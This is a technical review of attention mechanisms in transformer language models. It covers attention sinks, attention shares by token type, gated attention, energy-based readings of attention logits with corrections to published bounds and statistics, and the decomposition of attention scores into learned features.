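| Content tokens 65 or more back | 18.4% |
| Function tokens 65 or more back | 17.3% |
| Induction targets (two kinds) | 3.4% |
| An earlier occurrence of the token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| Number and format tokens | 3.2% |
| The start of a sentence or paragraph | 2.5% |
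| The matching quote or bracket | 0.1% |

These figures are shares of attention, not enrichments, so they don't account for how many keys each group contains. If a query token has 1,500 visible keys, removing the first 64 positions leaves about 1,436. The previous token is only one of these, so its 8.1% is more than 100 times an even share. Tokens 65 or more back make up about 95% of the remaining keys but receive less than half of the attention.

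Punctuation has no category of its own in the census. A comma three tokens back counts as "2 to 8 tokens back", while one 100 tokens back counts as a distant function token. A comma counts as a sink if it is among the first 64 tokens or draws enough attention. Newlines appear both in Oskin's definition of sinks and among the examples of distant function tokens. The census therefore doesn't show how much attention punctuation receives, only that matching quotes and brackets get very little.

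Most heads mix several operations. In the median head, the largest operation receives only 23% of non-sink attention, and Oskin classes 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse. Distant content is the largest operation for 490 heads, the previous token for 214, and the band from 17 to 64 tokens back for 208. But this ranking depends on how finely one divides the operations. When Oskin merges them into four families, 191 heads count as almost purely local. Distant content also includes hundreds of keys, unlike the previous token, so it might be the largest operation even for a head that spread its attention evenly.

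About a third of the heads (323) account for half of the non-sink attention. If it were spread evenly, 512 heads would account for half, so the concentration is only moderate.

Oskin also tested whether the tokens that heads attend to help predict the model's next word. For the 16 heads that best read distant content, Oskin found the earlier occurrence of the current token that the heads attend to and predicted the word that followed it. Adding this rule to a simple forecaster based on word counts raised its agreement with the model's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. The best rule that chose the occurrence from the text alone added at most 0.96 points. For the 16 heads with the most attention to distant function tokens, the gain was at most 0.14 points.

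Oskin concludes from this that distant commas, articles and newlines receive attention without supplying any information the query token uses. The test is too narrow to support that conclusion, because it can only detect heads whose targets help by copying the next word. If the vector at a comma contained a summary of the preceding clause, a head that used the summary could fail the test completely.

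Another experiment supports the no-op account more directly. At layers 0 and 8, Oskin spread the attention that each head gave to sinks evenly over the last 64 tokens. This harmed the model's predictions more than setting the head's output to zero, as one would expect if sinks keep irrelevant information out of the model.

### Attention from the answer

In Oskin's census, the mix of operations hardly changes with depth. Local attention makes up 48% to 57% in every group of layers, and distant content 18% to 19%. *LayerCake* finds that the split by token type does change with depth. It measures attention from the first token of the answer in Llama 2-7B, averaged over the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Punctuation receives the most attention in layers 0 to 4. Content words gain share from layer 5 to layer 16, lose some of it up to layer 27, and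 gain again in the last four layers. Function words receive little attention throughout.

However, *LayerCake* counts the start marker as punctuation. In its example, "What is the most popular sport in Japan?", the only tokens in this group are the start marker and the question mark. The start marker receives strong attention in nearly all layers, so the early lead of "punctuation" may have little to do with full stops and commas. If attention were spread evenly across the tokens in the example, this group would receive 20% and the other two groups 40% each.

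The researchers blocked attention to one token type at a time, in one of four groups of layers (0–4, 5–16, 17–27 and 28–31). They set the attention logits of those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax and measured how much accuracy fell on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. Accuracy fell most when they blocked attention in the early layers. Among the token types, blocking punctuation lowered accuracy the most and blocking function words lowered it the least.

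This is better evidence than the attention shares because it measures an effect on the answers. But blocking "punctuation" also blocks the start marker, which *LayerCake* suggests as a possible reason for the large drop. The softmax then moves the blocked attention to the remaining words, so the harm could come from too much attention to those words rather than from losing anything the punctuation supplied. Separating these explanations would require blocking the start marker and the ordinary punctuation marks in turn.

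The same paper also has a table of scores by layer and token type for a decoding method that moves the original model's predictions away from the damaged model's. These scores are separate from the results of this test. A high score means that the damage produced mistakes that were useful to move away from. With this method, blocking content words in layers 5 to 16 raised one TruthfulQA score from 34.2% to 37.7%.

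### Attention by part of speech

*Integral Transformer* compares three versions of a 22-layer, 1.2-billion-parameter model built on the Llama 2 design. The query tokens come from a candidate answer, and the key tokens include the question and the whole prompt around it. The 1,600 samples are 200 from each of eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. In the ordinary version, the group made up of special tokens and punctuation receives the most attention.

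Because of the softmax across the four groups, even a head that gave all its attention to special tokens and punctuation would score only $e/(e+3)$, or 48%, and the three other groups would get 17.5% each. For a single head in the ordinary version, one can undo the distortion. If $p_t$ is the score after the softmax, the original share is

$$s_t = \ln p_t - \frac{1}{4}\sum_u \ln p_u + \frac{1}{4}$$

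This works because the original shares add up to one. It isn't exact for the published curves, which average the scores over heads after the softmax.

In the second version, the Differential Transformer, each head subtracts a multiple of one attention map from another. This moves attention sharply away from special tokens and punctuation to the other groups. The third version, the Integral Transformer, averages several sets of logits before the softmax, and its distribution of attention mostly falls between those of the other two. Average accuracy was 47.2% for the ordinary version, 47.6% for the Differential Transformer and 48.9% for the Integral Transformer. The researchers infer that models should keep some attention to special tokens and punctuation. The results fit this inference, but the versions also differ in how they compute their scores, so the better accuracy may have another cause.

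### Why the counts don't combine

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects a type's share.

| Model | Query tokens | Sorting of key tokens | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | All tokens of single sentences | 16 parts of speech | Removed |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 per passage of a novel | Mainly by distance | Removed with other sinks |
| Llama 2-7B | First token of the answer | Three types | Counted as punctuation |
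| 1.2-billion-parameter model | All tokens of a candidate answer | Four types | Grouped with punctuation |

Suppose a query token gives 50% of its attention to the start marker, 10% to a nearby comma, 10% to a comma 100 tokens back and 30% to content words. *LayerCake* would count the start marker as punctuation and report 70% for punctuation. Vig and Belinkov would remove the first token and report 40% of the remaining attention. *Integral Transformer* would group special tokens with punctuation, for a total of 70%, and report 38% after the softmax. Oskin's census would add 20% to a local band for the nearby comma and 20% to distant function tokens for the other.

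The choice of query tokens can't be corrected for afterwards in this way. The first token of an answer has to draw on the question, while a token in the middle of a novel may depend only on the last few words. If the two give different shares of their attention to punctuation, the difference may come from the task rather than the model.

### Models with another way to add nothing

Changing the architecture avoids some of these problems, because one can apply the same count before and after the change. It also tests the no-op account, as Bondarenko and colleagues did for BERT with a modified softmax. If that account is right, heads that have another way to add little to the residual stream should attend less to the first token.

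*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows how a sink can act as a volume control. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, its attention weight $\alpha_{i1}$ only reduces what the other tokens contribute. The output is the one the head would produce without the first token, multiplied by

$$1 - \alpha_{i1} = \sigma\Big(\ln \sum_{j \geq 2} e^{z_{ij}} - z_{i1}\Big)$$

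where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, which always lies between 0 and 1. A weight of 0.9 on the first token reduces the output to a tenth.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave the heads this control directly. They multiplied each number in a head's output by a learned gate:

$$o_i' = \sigma(W x_i) \odot o_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the query token's vector, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors element by element. When the gate is near zero, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attends to. The researchers trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model, each on 400 billion tokens.

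| Version | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Gate for each number in the output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Gates shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Gate restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

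The no-op account explains this pattern well. The restricted gate can't close, and with it the first token gets nearly as much attention as without any gate. A gate on the value vectors depends on the key token, so it can't silence a head for one query token and leave it active for another. Shared gates can't silence one head alone. (Qiu and colleagues write that these two versions don't reduce attention to the first token, but in their own figures it falls by about a third.)

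*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports a similar result. Gates that depend on a token's current vector remove the need for sinks when each head or each number has its own gate. Strong sinks remain when the gates are computed only from a token's position or initial word vector. This suggests that whether a head should add something depends on the context, not just on which word is the query token. A rule such as "attend to the sink unless the token is a noun" would then be too simple for most heads.

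These results are weaker evidence about today's largest models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the evidence from Qiu and colleagues covers texts of up to 128,000 tokens and a model with a different architecture from those now in use.

A learned sink term, like the extra logit in gpt-oss, is a weaker substitute. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding such a logit $b$ to the softmax is the same as multiplying the ordinary weights by a gate:

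$$\tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\sigma\Big(\ln \sum_k e^{z_{ik}} - b\Big)$$

In "Rain fell.", the logits were 1, 0 and 2. With $b = 4$, the gate is 0.17, and the weights shrink from 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67 to 0.04, 0.02 and 0.11. The formula is the same as the one for the first token, except that $b$ replaces the first token's logit. But $b$ is fixed for each head, whereas the first token's logit changes with the query token.

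This may be why learned sinks don't fully replace the first token. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the developers tested a learned sink like the one in gpt-oss. It absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. They left the learned sink out of their final design. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* offers another explanation for gpt-oss. The extra logit has no value vector, so a head can't use it to add a constant vector to every token. The model may still rely on the start marker's value vector for that.

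There is much less evidence from gates about punctuation. Qiu and colleagues tracked only the first token. Their gate acts after the softmax, so the weights still sum to one, and adding the gate raised the share of all other tokens from 53.3% to 95.2%. Some of this increase may well have gone to punctuation. Shares by token type would also be harder to interpret in a gated model, because the weights hardly matter when the gate is nearly closed. Each row would need to be multiplied by its gate value before adding up the shares.

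*What Layers When* (2025) reports gate values for punctuation, but its gates are of a different kind. They determine whether the model can skip a layer's computation for a given token. The start marker gets the highest values, and punctuation also scores exceptionally high in all layers. These values measure how important it is to process a token, not how much attention it receives from other tokens. Punctuation may score high because it collects information about the text, but that can't explain the start marker's even higher values, since in a decoder the start marker can't attend to any other token.

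## Sixteen language models: the score before softmax as an energy

The shares in the last section are all based on attention weights, which exist only after the softmax. Keys with logits 5 and 10 below the highest in their row both get less than 1% of the top key's weight, so a comma with a low score and one with an extremely low score look alike when the weights are added up. *RCStat* (2025) illustrates this with one head of a Llama-3B model, where differences between prompt tokens are plain before the softmax and hard to see after it. Adding up the weights loses this information, but the softmax alone preserves it, because the logarithms of the weights equal the logits up to one constant per row.

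Lee converts the attention logits in 16 language models into energies. Other researchers use "energy" for at least three different quantities, and the choice of quantity affects which pairs count as strong.

### Four energies for the same pair

Lee's energy is the logit minus its row's average:

$$E_{ij} = z_{ij} - \bar z_i$$

In "Rain fell.", with "fell" as the query token, the logits are 1, 0 and 2. Subtracting their average, 1, gives energies of 0, −1 and 1. Lee shows that a pair's energy is also the logarithm of its attention weight divided by the geometric mean of the weights in its row. The full stop's weight is therefore $e^1$, or about 2.7, times the geometric mean. A token with zero energy has a weight equal to the geometric mean, which is lower than the even share unless all the weights are equal. "Rain", for example, has an energy of zero and a weight of 0.24, while the even share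 is 0.33.

Physicists use the opposite sign, so that a strong link has a low energy. Huo and Johnson (2025), in *Capturing AI's Attention*, treat every token as a spin, one of the small magnets in a physicist's model of a magnet. The energy of two spins is the negative of their logit:

$$H_{ij} = -\,x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}$$

Huo and Johnson treat the score before softmax as an energy, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The softmax then becomes the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a system in thermal equilibrium. Unlike the usual coupling between two magnets, this energy depends on direction, so "fell" attending to "Rain" has a different energy from "Rain" attending to "fell". The correspondence is exact, but so far it only renames the score. Huo and Johnson use it to explain why models repeat themselves or suddenly switch to harmful words, in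 examples with a four-word vocabulary and weight matrices that all leave their inputs unchanged.

*YuriiFormer* (Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2026) uses an interaction energy that sums $e^{\langle x_i, x_j\rangle}$ over all pairs of tokens. With learned queries and keys, each pair's term becomes $e^{z_{ij}}$, its attention weight before normalisation. An attention layer then moves each token along the gradient of this sum, after rescaling the gradient for that token and applying the value matrix. Zimin and colleagues don't claim that transformers always raise or always lower the energy, because the value matrix can turn attraction between tokens into repulsion.

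The last kind comes from modern Hopfield networks, which retrieve a stored pattern by moving downhill on an energy surface. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, describe a transformer built on this principle. Apart from a temperature setting, its attention energy is the negative of the following quantity, summed over query tokens and heads:

$$F_i = \ln \sum_j e^{z_{ij}}$$

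This log-sum-exp gives one number for a whole row, 2.41 for "fell". (The paper's version leaves out each token's pair with itself.) Removing key $j$ lowers $F_i$ by $-\ln(1-\alpha_{ij})$, which can serve as the number for a single pair.

| Quantity | "Rain" | "fell" | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Lee's energy | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Spin energy, with the logit scaled | −1 | 0 | −2 |
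| Term in the interaction energy | 2.7 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Fall in log-sum-exp without this key | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

All of these measures rank the keys within a row in the same order of strength, but they can disagree when comparing pairs from different rows. For example, a query token with logits of 5, 5 and 5 has spin energies of −5 and interaction terms of 148, so by those measures each of its pairs is far stronger than the pair of "fell" and the full stop. By Lee's measure, its pairs have an energy of zero and are weaker than that pair.

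### Why the log-sum-exp is not a sum over pairs

The log-sum-exp is closely tied to the attention weights. If one logit changes slightly, $F_i$ changes in proportion to that key's weight:

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_{ij}} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{z_{ik}}} = \alpha_{ij}$$

The same definition gives $\alpha_{ij} = e^{z_{ij} - F_i}$, and therefore $F_i = z_{ij} - \ln \alpha_{ij}$ for every key in the row. Since this holds for each key, it also holds for their average, weighted by $\alpha_{ij}$:

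$$F_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} z_{ij} - \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

The first part is the average logit, weighted by attention, and the second is the entropy of the row, which increases as attention spreads more evenly. For "fell" they are 1.58 and 0.83, which add up to 2.41.

Each part is written as a sum over keys, but every term contains a weight that depends on all the logits in its row. No rewriting can remove this dependence, because the second derivative of $F_i$ with respect to the logits of two different keys is $-\alpha_{ij}\alpha_{ik}$, and for a plain sum over pairs it would be zero. The dependence is also why the falls in the last row of the table add up to 1.47 and not to 2.41.

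Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, equate $-F_i$ with the free energy of physics, which is the average energy minus temperature times entropy. They prove that the softmax weights give the lowest possible free energy, and therefore the highest possible $F_i$. With equal weights of one third, the two parts for "fell" would be 1 and 1.10, so their sum would be only 2.10.

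They also interpret an attention layer as one step downhill on this energy. This requires the value matrix to be a multiple of the query-key matrix, but they acknowledge that ordinary models learn the value matrix separately. The transformer that Krotov and colleagues describe has no separate value matrix. So in an ordinary head, the log-sum-exp and the other three energies describe where the attention goes, but not what the value vectors pass on.

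### What Lee measured

Lee's 16 models range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters and belong to seven families: GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, Qwen-2.5, Llama 3.2, Phi-2 and Mistral. All are decoders trained mainly on English. The texts are excerpts of about 3,000 words from Dickens, Darwin, *Hamlet*, the King James Bible and Adam Smith, and the models read up to 1,024 tokens at a time.

Some of what Lee calls invariants would hold for any table of numbers. Each row of energies sums to zero because Lee has subtracted its average. Lee also joins the rows into one long signal and finds that the correlations within rows add up to exactly half of its total squared energy, in all 400 measurements. This follows from the zero sums too. (Lee attributes the other half to correlations between rows, but those add up to zero. Multiplying each entry of one row by each entry of another and adding the products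 gives the product of the two row sums.)

In one head of Llama-3.2-1B, the first token, as a key, has an average energy of 6.1 over all query tokens, and the pairs of a token with itself average 1.5. The energy map also has vertical stripes where a key scores high or low for every query token. The low-energy stripes are new information, because they would be almost invisible on a map of attention weights.

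One can see where the stripes come from by writing the energy in terms of the vectors. Subtracting a row's average logit is the same as subtracting the average key, $\bar k$, from every key:

$$E_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot (k_j - \bar k)}{\sqrt d} = \frac{\bar q \cdot (k_j - \bar k)}{\sqrt d} + \frac{(q_i - \bar q)\cdot (k_j - \bar k)}{\sqrt d}$$

Here $\bar q$ is the average query vector. The first term doesn't depend on the query token, so it gives each key the same score in every row and produces a stripe. Whatever is specific to a pair is in the second term. (In a decoder the average key changes from row to row, because each row has different visible keys, so there the split is only approximate.)

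### Even keys and concentrated attention

Lee's main finding is about the lengths of the key vectors. For a text of $L$ tokens, Lee defines their concentration as

$$\mu_K = \frac{L \cdot \max_j \lVert k_j\rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert k_j\rVert^2}$$

This is 1 if all keys are equally long and $L$ if only one of them has nonzero length. It is typically about 1.5 in trained models, so the longest key is only about 22% longer than the root-mean-square length. It is at most 5 in 99.8% of the 5,888 sets of key vectors in the 16 models.

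This may seem hard to reconcile with attention sinks in decoders, but a key needn't be long to attract attention. Suppose a head uses vectors of 64 numbers, and the query and all 256 visible keys have a length of exactly 8. A key's logit is then 8 times the cosine of its angle to the query. If the first key is at 40° to the query and the others are at right angles to it, the first has a logit of 6.13 and the others have 0. After subtracting the average, the first token's energy is 6.1, as in Lee's example, and its attention weight is

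$$\frac{e^{6.13}}{e^{6.13} + 255} \approx 0.64$$

The first token thus gets 64% of the attention although the keys are perfectly even, with $\mu_K = 1$.

Lee suggests tracking $\mu_K$ during training and treating a value above 5 as a warning that a head has collapsed onto a few fixed targets. This would detect a head whose favoured key is unusually long, but not the head in the example, whose favoured key differs only in direction. Because $\mu_K$ measures only the longest key, it also wouldn't detect a single key that is much shorter than the rest.

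The first token's share of the attention in this example also depends on the number of visible tokens. With the same energy of 6.1 on the first token and equal energies on the others, the first token gets 98% of the attention among 16 tokens and 30% among 1,024. An average energy over all the query tokens in a text therefore can't be converted into an average attention weight.

### Checking the delocalisation lemma

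From the even keys, Lee concludes that the energies are delocalised, meaning that their variance is spread over many key positions. The argument uses a singular value decomposition, which writes the table of energies as a sum of simpler tables called components. Each component multiplies one list of numbers for the query tokens by another list $v$ for the key tokens, where the squares of the numbers in $v$ add up to one. Lee measures how concentrated such a list is by its inverse participation ratio:

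$$\text{IPR} = \sum_j v_j^4$$

$\text{IPR}\cdot L$ ranges from 1, when $v$ is spread evenly over $L$ keys so that each $v_j^2$ is $1/L$, to $L$, when $v$ is non-zero for only one key.

$\text{IPR}\cdot L$ is never below 1, so a valid upper bound on it can't tend to zero as the text gets longer. Lee's lemma gives a bound that does, and Lee describes this as the correct behaviour.

Redoing the algebra shows where the bound goes wrong. Each entry of $v$ is the dot product of a key (minus the average key) with some fixed vector $a$, whose length is at most $1/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the key matrix. So $v_j^4$ is at most $\lVert k_j\rVert^4/\sigma_{\min}^4$. Adding these up, and using $\mu_K$ to limit the longest key, gives

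$$\text{IPR} \le \frac{\mu_K\, d_h^2\, \kappa^4}{L} \quad\text{and so}\quad \text{IPR}\cdot L \le \mu_K\, d_h^2\, \kappa^4$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and $\kappa$ is the condition number of the key matrix, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. The factor $1/L$ cancels, so the bound doesn't shrink as the text gets longer.

The bound is also too high to be useful. With $d_h = 64$ and $\mu_K = 1.5$, it is at least 6,144, since $\kappa$ can't be less than 1. But $\text{IPR}\cdot L$ can never exceed $L$, which is at most 1,024 in Lee's tests. Bounding the largest $v_j^2$ first gives $\mu_K d_h \kappa^2$ instead. For a text of 256 tokens, this is less than $L$ only if $\kappa$ is below about 1.6, which means the keys must vary almost equally in every direction.

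The companion paper *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 5 April 2026) cites the lemma without correcting it. The claim that the energies are delocalised therefore rests on measurement. Lee finds averages of $\text{IPR}\cdot L$ between 2.85 and 3.63, while a list of random numbers from a normal distribution would give about 3. Taken at face value, the components are spread over the keys about as widely as in such a random list.

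### A concentrated component behind an average of 3

The companion paper also gives a reason to doubt this. For texts of $L = 256$ tokens, Lee reports the largest $v_j^2$ in a component, multiplied by $\sqrt{L} = 16$. The medians for the five models range from 2.5 to 5.6, and the maximum is 14. Dividing by 16 shows that a single key accounts for 16% to 35% of a component's squared size at the medians and 88% at the maximum. In a random list of this length, the largest entry would account for about 4%.

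One such key is enough to make $\text{IPR}\cdot L$ at least the square of the reported number, which gives lower bounds of 6 to 31 for the medians and up to 196 for the maximum. These bounds are hard to reconcile with averages near 3 if the medians cover all components alike. Half of the components would be at 6.25 or more and the rest at 1 or more, so the average would be at least 3.6, and at least 16 in the model with the highest median. The figures would be consistent if each median described the most concentrated component of a head. For example, one component at 31 and 63 components at 2.5 have an average of 2.9.

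The average can therefore be near 3 even if one component falls largely on one key. Which component that is matters, because they differ greatly in size. In the median head, the leading component holds 41% to 72% of the variance, depending on the model, and the first ten hold at least 90%. An average that weights all 64 or 128 components equally therefore mostly reflects ones that hardly affect the energies. If the leading component is concentrated on the first token, the energies are far from delocalised in any sense that matters for attention. Reporting the value for the leading component separately would show whether it is.

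These figures also include token pairs that the models never use. Lee decomposes the full grid, including each token's logits for later tokens, which a decoder masks. These masked pairs make up almost half of a 256 × 256 grid. With only the visible pairs, the first five components account for 76% of the variance instead of 89%, averaged over three models.

Attention could still be concentrated even if the variance were fully delocalised. In the row of 256 tokens with an energy of 6.1 on the first, if the other energies are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 1, the first token has only 13% of the row's squared energy but still gets about 52% of the attention. This is because very low energies contribute as much to the variance as very high ones, but receive almost no attention after the softmax.

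Lee's own test of low-rank approximations gives a similar result. Rebuilding the energies from ten components keeps at least 90% of their variance in the median head. After the softmax, however, 16% to 23% of the attention in an average row ends up on the wrong keys, and 45% to 66% in the worst row.

In the companion paper, Lee examines where this structure comes from by comparing the energies with each head's learned query-key matrix. Reaching 90% of the variance takes 2 to 11 components for the energies and 38 to 75 for the matrix. (The abstract says this covers 5,888 heads in five models, but the heads listed for those five add up to 2,928. The larger figure is the total for the 16 models.) Lee concludes that the structure comes from the text and not from the weights. This is only partly right, since the weights of earlier layers help produce the vectors that a head receives. But the result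 does mean that one can't identify a head's strongest pairs from its query-key matrix without running the model on a text.

### A spin model tested on GPT-2

Huo and Johnson tested their spin energy only on toy vocabularies. Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, applied it to the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. (This is Seung-Cheol Lee, not the Lee of the energy field.) They wrote 20 prompts, such as "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Germany is", each with a right and a wrong continuation, here "Berlin" and "Rome". For every head they calculated how strongly its output favours the right word over the wrong one:

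$$\Delta L_{\text{head}} = \Big(W_O \sum_j \alpha_j v_j\Big)\cdot (e_{\text{right}} - e_{\text{wrong}})$$

The sum runs over the prompt's tokens, with the last token as the query token. Here $v_j$ is the value vector before the output matrix $W_O$ is applied, and the $e$ are word vectors. They compared this number with the difference between the two words in GPT-2's actual output across the 20 prompts.

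The reported correlation of about −0.70 comes from a single head, head 5 of layer 3, and is the strongest among the 144 heads. Its p-value of 0.00074 would be convincing if the head had been chosen in advance. Because it was selected as the best of 144, the usual correction requires a p-value below 0.05/144, or 0.00035. If the heads were independent and none had any real relation to the output, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one would have a p-value this low.

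The best match is also negative, which nothing in the spin model predicts. This head tends to favour the wrong word when the language model as a whole favours the right one. Bhattacharjee and Lee call it an antagonistic head.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers removed head 5's output on one prompt, "Lions are carnivores. Cows are", where GPT-2 wrongly prefers "omnivores" to "herbivores" by 0.85. If the head works against the right answer, removing it should narrow this gap, but the gap widened slightly, to 0.88. Removing a control head, chosen for its low correlation, widened it to 1.72. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that many heads jointly determine the output. The results hardly confirm head 5's role, though the abstract says the ablations confirm a causal link.

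The test also provides little evidence about the energy of token pairs. Bhattacharjee and Lee's formula includes the value and output matrices, although they write that they separate the query-key interactions from the value pathway. A head could score well because of the value and output matrices alone, even with its attention spread evenly. Repeating the calculation with even weights would show how much the energies add. Bhattacharjee and Lee also feed every head the initial word vectors of the prompt, while a head in layer 3 of the running model receives vectors that three layers have already changed. Their number may therefore be quite different from what the head actually contributes.

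### Sorting the energies by token type

Neither study sorts token pairs by type. Lee singles out the first token and the diagonal, which are positions, and Bhattacharjee and Lee sum the contributions of all prompt tokens before comparing. Sorting Lee's data by type would take little extra work. One could label the tokens as *Integral Transformer* does, with nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as content words, and give the first token its own class.

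The usual shares wouldn't work, however, because the energies in each row sum to zero, so there is no total to divide. Using a type's average energy instead can be misleading. Suppose a query token sees 90 words and 10 commas. One comma has an energy of 5, the other nine have −1 each, and the words have 0.04 each. The commas' average energy is −0.4, lower than the words' average, yet the commas get 62% of the attention, nearly all of it going to the comma with an energy of 5.

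A log-sum-exp for each type avoids this. If $n_t$ is the number of visible keys of type $t$, one can calculate

$$G_{it} = \ln\Big(\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j \in t} e^{E_{ij}}\Big)$$

The difference in $G$ between two types is then the logarithm of the ratio between their attention per token. In the example, $G$ is 2.7 for the commas and 0.04 for the words, so a comma gets about 14 times as much attention as a word on average. The weights already give this ratio, but comparing $G$ with the plain average shows whether a high $G$ comes from one token or from the type as a whole. When $G$ is 2.7 and the plain average is −0.4, a single comma accounts for the high $G$, and commas in general score low. If both were high, the head would favour commas as a type.

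Separating the stripes, the part of the energy that is the same for every query token, from the rest would also help. If punctuation scores high in the stripes, the head favours it whichever token it is updating, as with an attention sink. If punctuation scores high only in the rest, and mainly when the query tokens are, say, verbs, the head may be matching verbs with clause boundaries. A table of shares summed over all query tokens cannot distinguish these two heads.

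The length of the query vector also affects any ranking of pairs from different rows by energy. Subtracting the row average removes a constant, but doubling the query vector still doubles every energy in its row. A list of the strongest pairs in a text would therefore favour a few query tokens with long vectors and the token types they attend to. Ranking the keys within each row avoids this, but explaining what in a comma's vector gives it a high score still requires splitting the logit into the features of the two tokens.

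## Splitting one pair's score into the features that cause it

In "Rain fell.", the pair of "fell" and the full stop has a logit of 2. To find out how much of this comes from "fell" being a verb, say, and how much from a general preference for full stops, one can use the fact that the logit is bilinear: it is linear in the query token's vector and also in the key token's vector. If each vector is a sum of parts, the logit is a sum with one term for every pair of parts:

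$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_a \sum_b p_a^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, r_b$$

Here the $p_a$ are the parts of the query token's vector, the $r_b$ are the parts of the key token's vector, and $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ combines the head's query and key matrices.

Suppose "fell", as the query token, has a feature for verbs, a feature for the past tense and a bias, which is a part that all tokens share. On the key side, "Rain" has a noun feature, the full stop has a delimiter feature, "fell" has neither, and all three have a bias. The terms could then look like this (the figures are invented):

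| Query part | Noun | Delimiter | Key-side bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Past tense | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Query-side bias | −0.1 | 1.8 | 0 |

Summing the columns for each key's parts gives logits of 1 for "Rain", 0 for "fell" and 2 for the full stop, as before. Of the full stop's 2, 1.8 comes from the query-side bias. Every query token has this bias, so it raises the full stop's score in every row and produces a stripe. "Rain" gets its score from the verb feature, so a query token that isn't a verb would give it much less. The last column adds the same amount to every key in the row, so it doesn't change the softmax output.

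Real expansions are much larger. They also have an error part on each side, which contains what the chosen features don't reproduce. If each token has 50 active features, a bias and an error, a single logit has 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms.

### Comparing a key with its competitors

A key's attention weight depends on its logit relative to those of the other keys, so a term that raises its logit can still lower its weight. In the table, the verb feature adds 0.2 to the full stop's logit but 1.3 to the logit of "Rain". Without the verb feature, the full stop's weight would rise from 0.67 to 0.79. Someone looking only at the full stop's logit would wrongly conclude that the verb feature increases attention to it.

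Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore use relative attention, which is a key's logit minus the average logit of the other keys:

$$r_{ij} = z_{ij} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k \neq j} z_{ik}$$

With $m$ visible keys, relative attention is Lee's row-centred energy multiplied by $m/(m-1)$. It is linear in the logits, so it splits into the same parts. The full stop's relative attention is 1.5. The query-side bias contributes 1.85, the past tense 0.15 and the verb feature −0.5, which now has the right sign.

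A key with more than an even share of the attention always has positive relative attention, but the reverse doesn't hold. If three keys have logits of 5, 1 and −5, the second has a relative attention of 1 and gets less than 2% of the weight. The plain average counts a key that gets almost no attention as much as the strongest competitor. The softmax doesn't, as one can see from the effect of small changes $\delta z$ in the logits:

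$$\delta \ln \alpha_{ij} \approx \delta z_{ij} - \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,\delta z_{ik}$$

This comparison uses an average weighted by attention, so the competing tokens that receive the most attention count most. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines Franco and Crovella's method by measuring effects on the softmax weights directly to improve accuracy.

### Learned sparse features

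The algebra does not determine what the parts should be. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues obtain the parts from sparse autoencoders. These networks learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few of those directions. Researchers then label each direction, or feature, by the texts in which it is active.

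One of the prompts Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". They identified the heads that carry information from the first "Sally" to the prediction, then listed the largest terms in those heads' logits. Two kinds of key-side feature stood out, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the second kind from "Sally" only in these heads' attention computation, the model named other typical aunts instead.

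They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. When they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because later heads otherwise compensate. An accurate list of the causes of one head's score may therefore be of little use for predicting what would happen if those causes were removed.

A second prompt, about "Aunt Mary Sue", shows how one score can have several causes. When the query token is the second "Mary", its "Mary" feature interacts with the key's feature for tokens that follow "Mary", and its aunt-or-uncle feature interacts with the key's aunt-or-uncle feature. Both interactions increase the head's attention to the same token, and they do so largely independently because the cross terms are weak.

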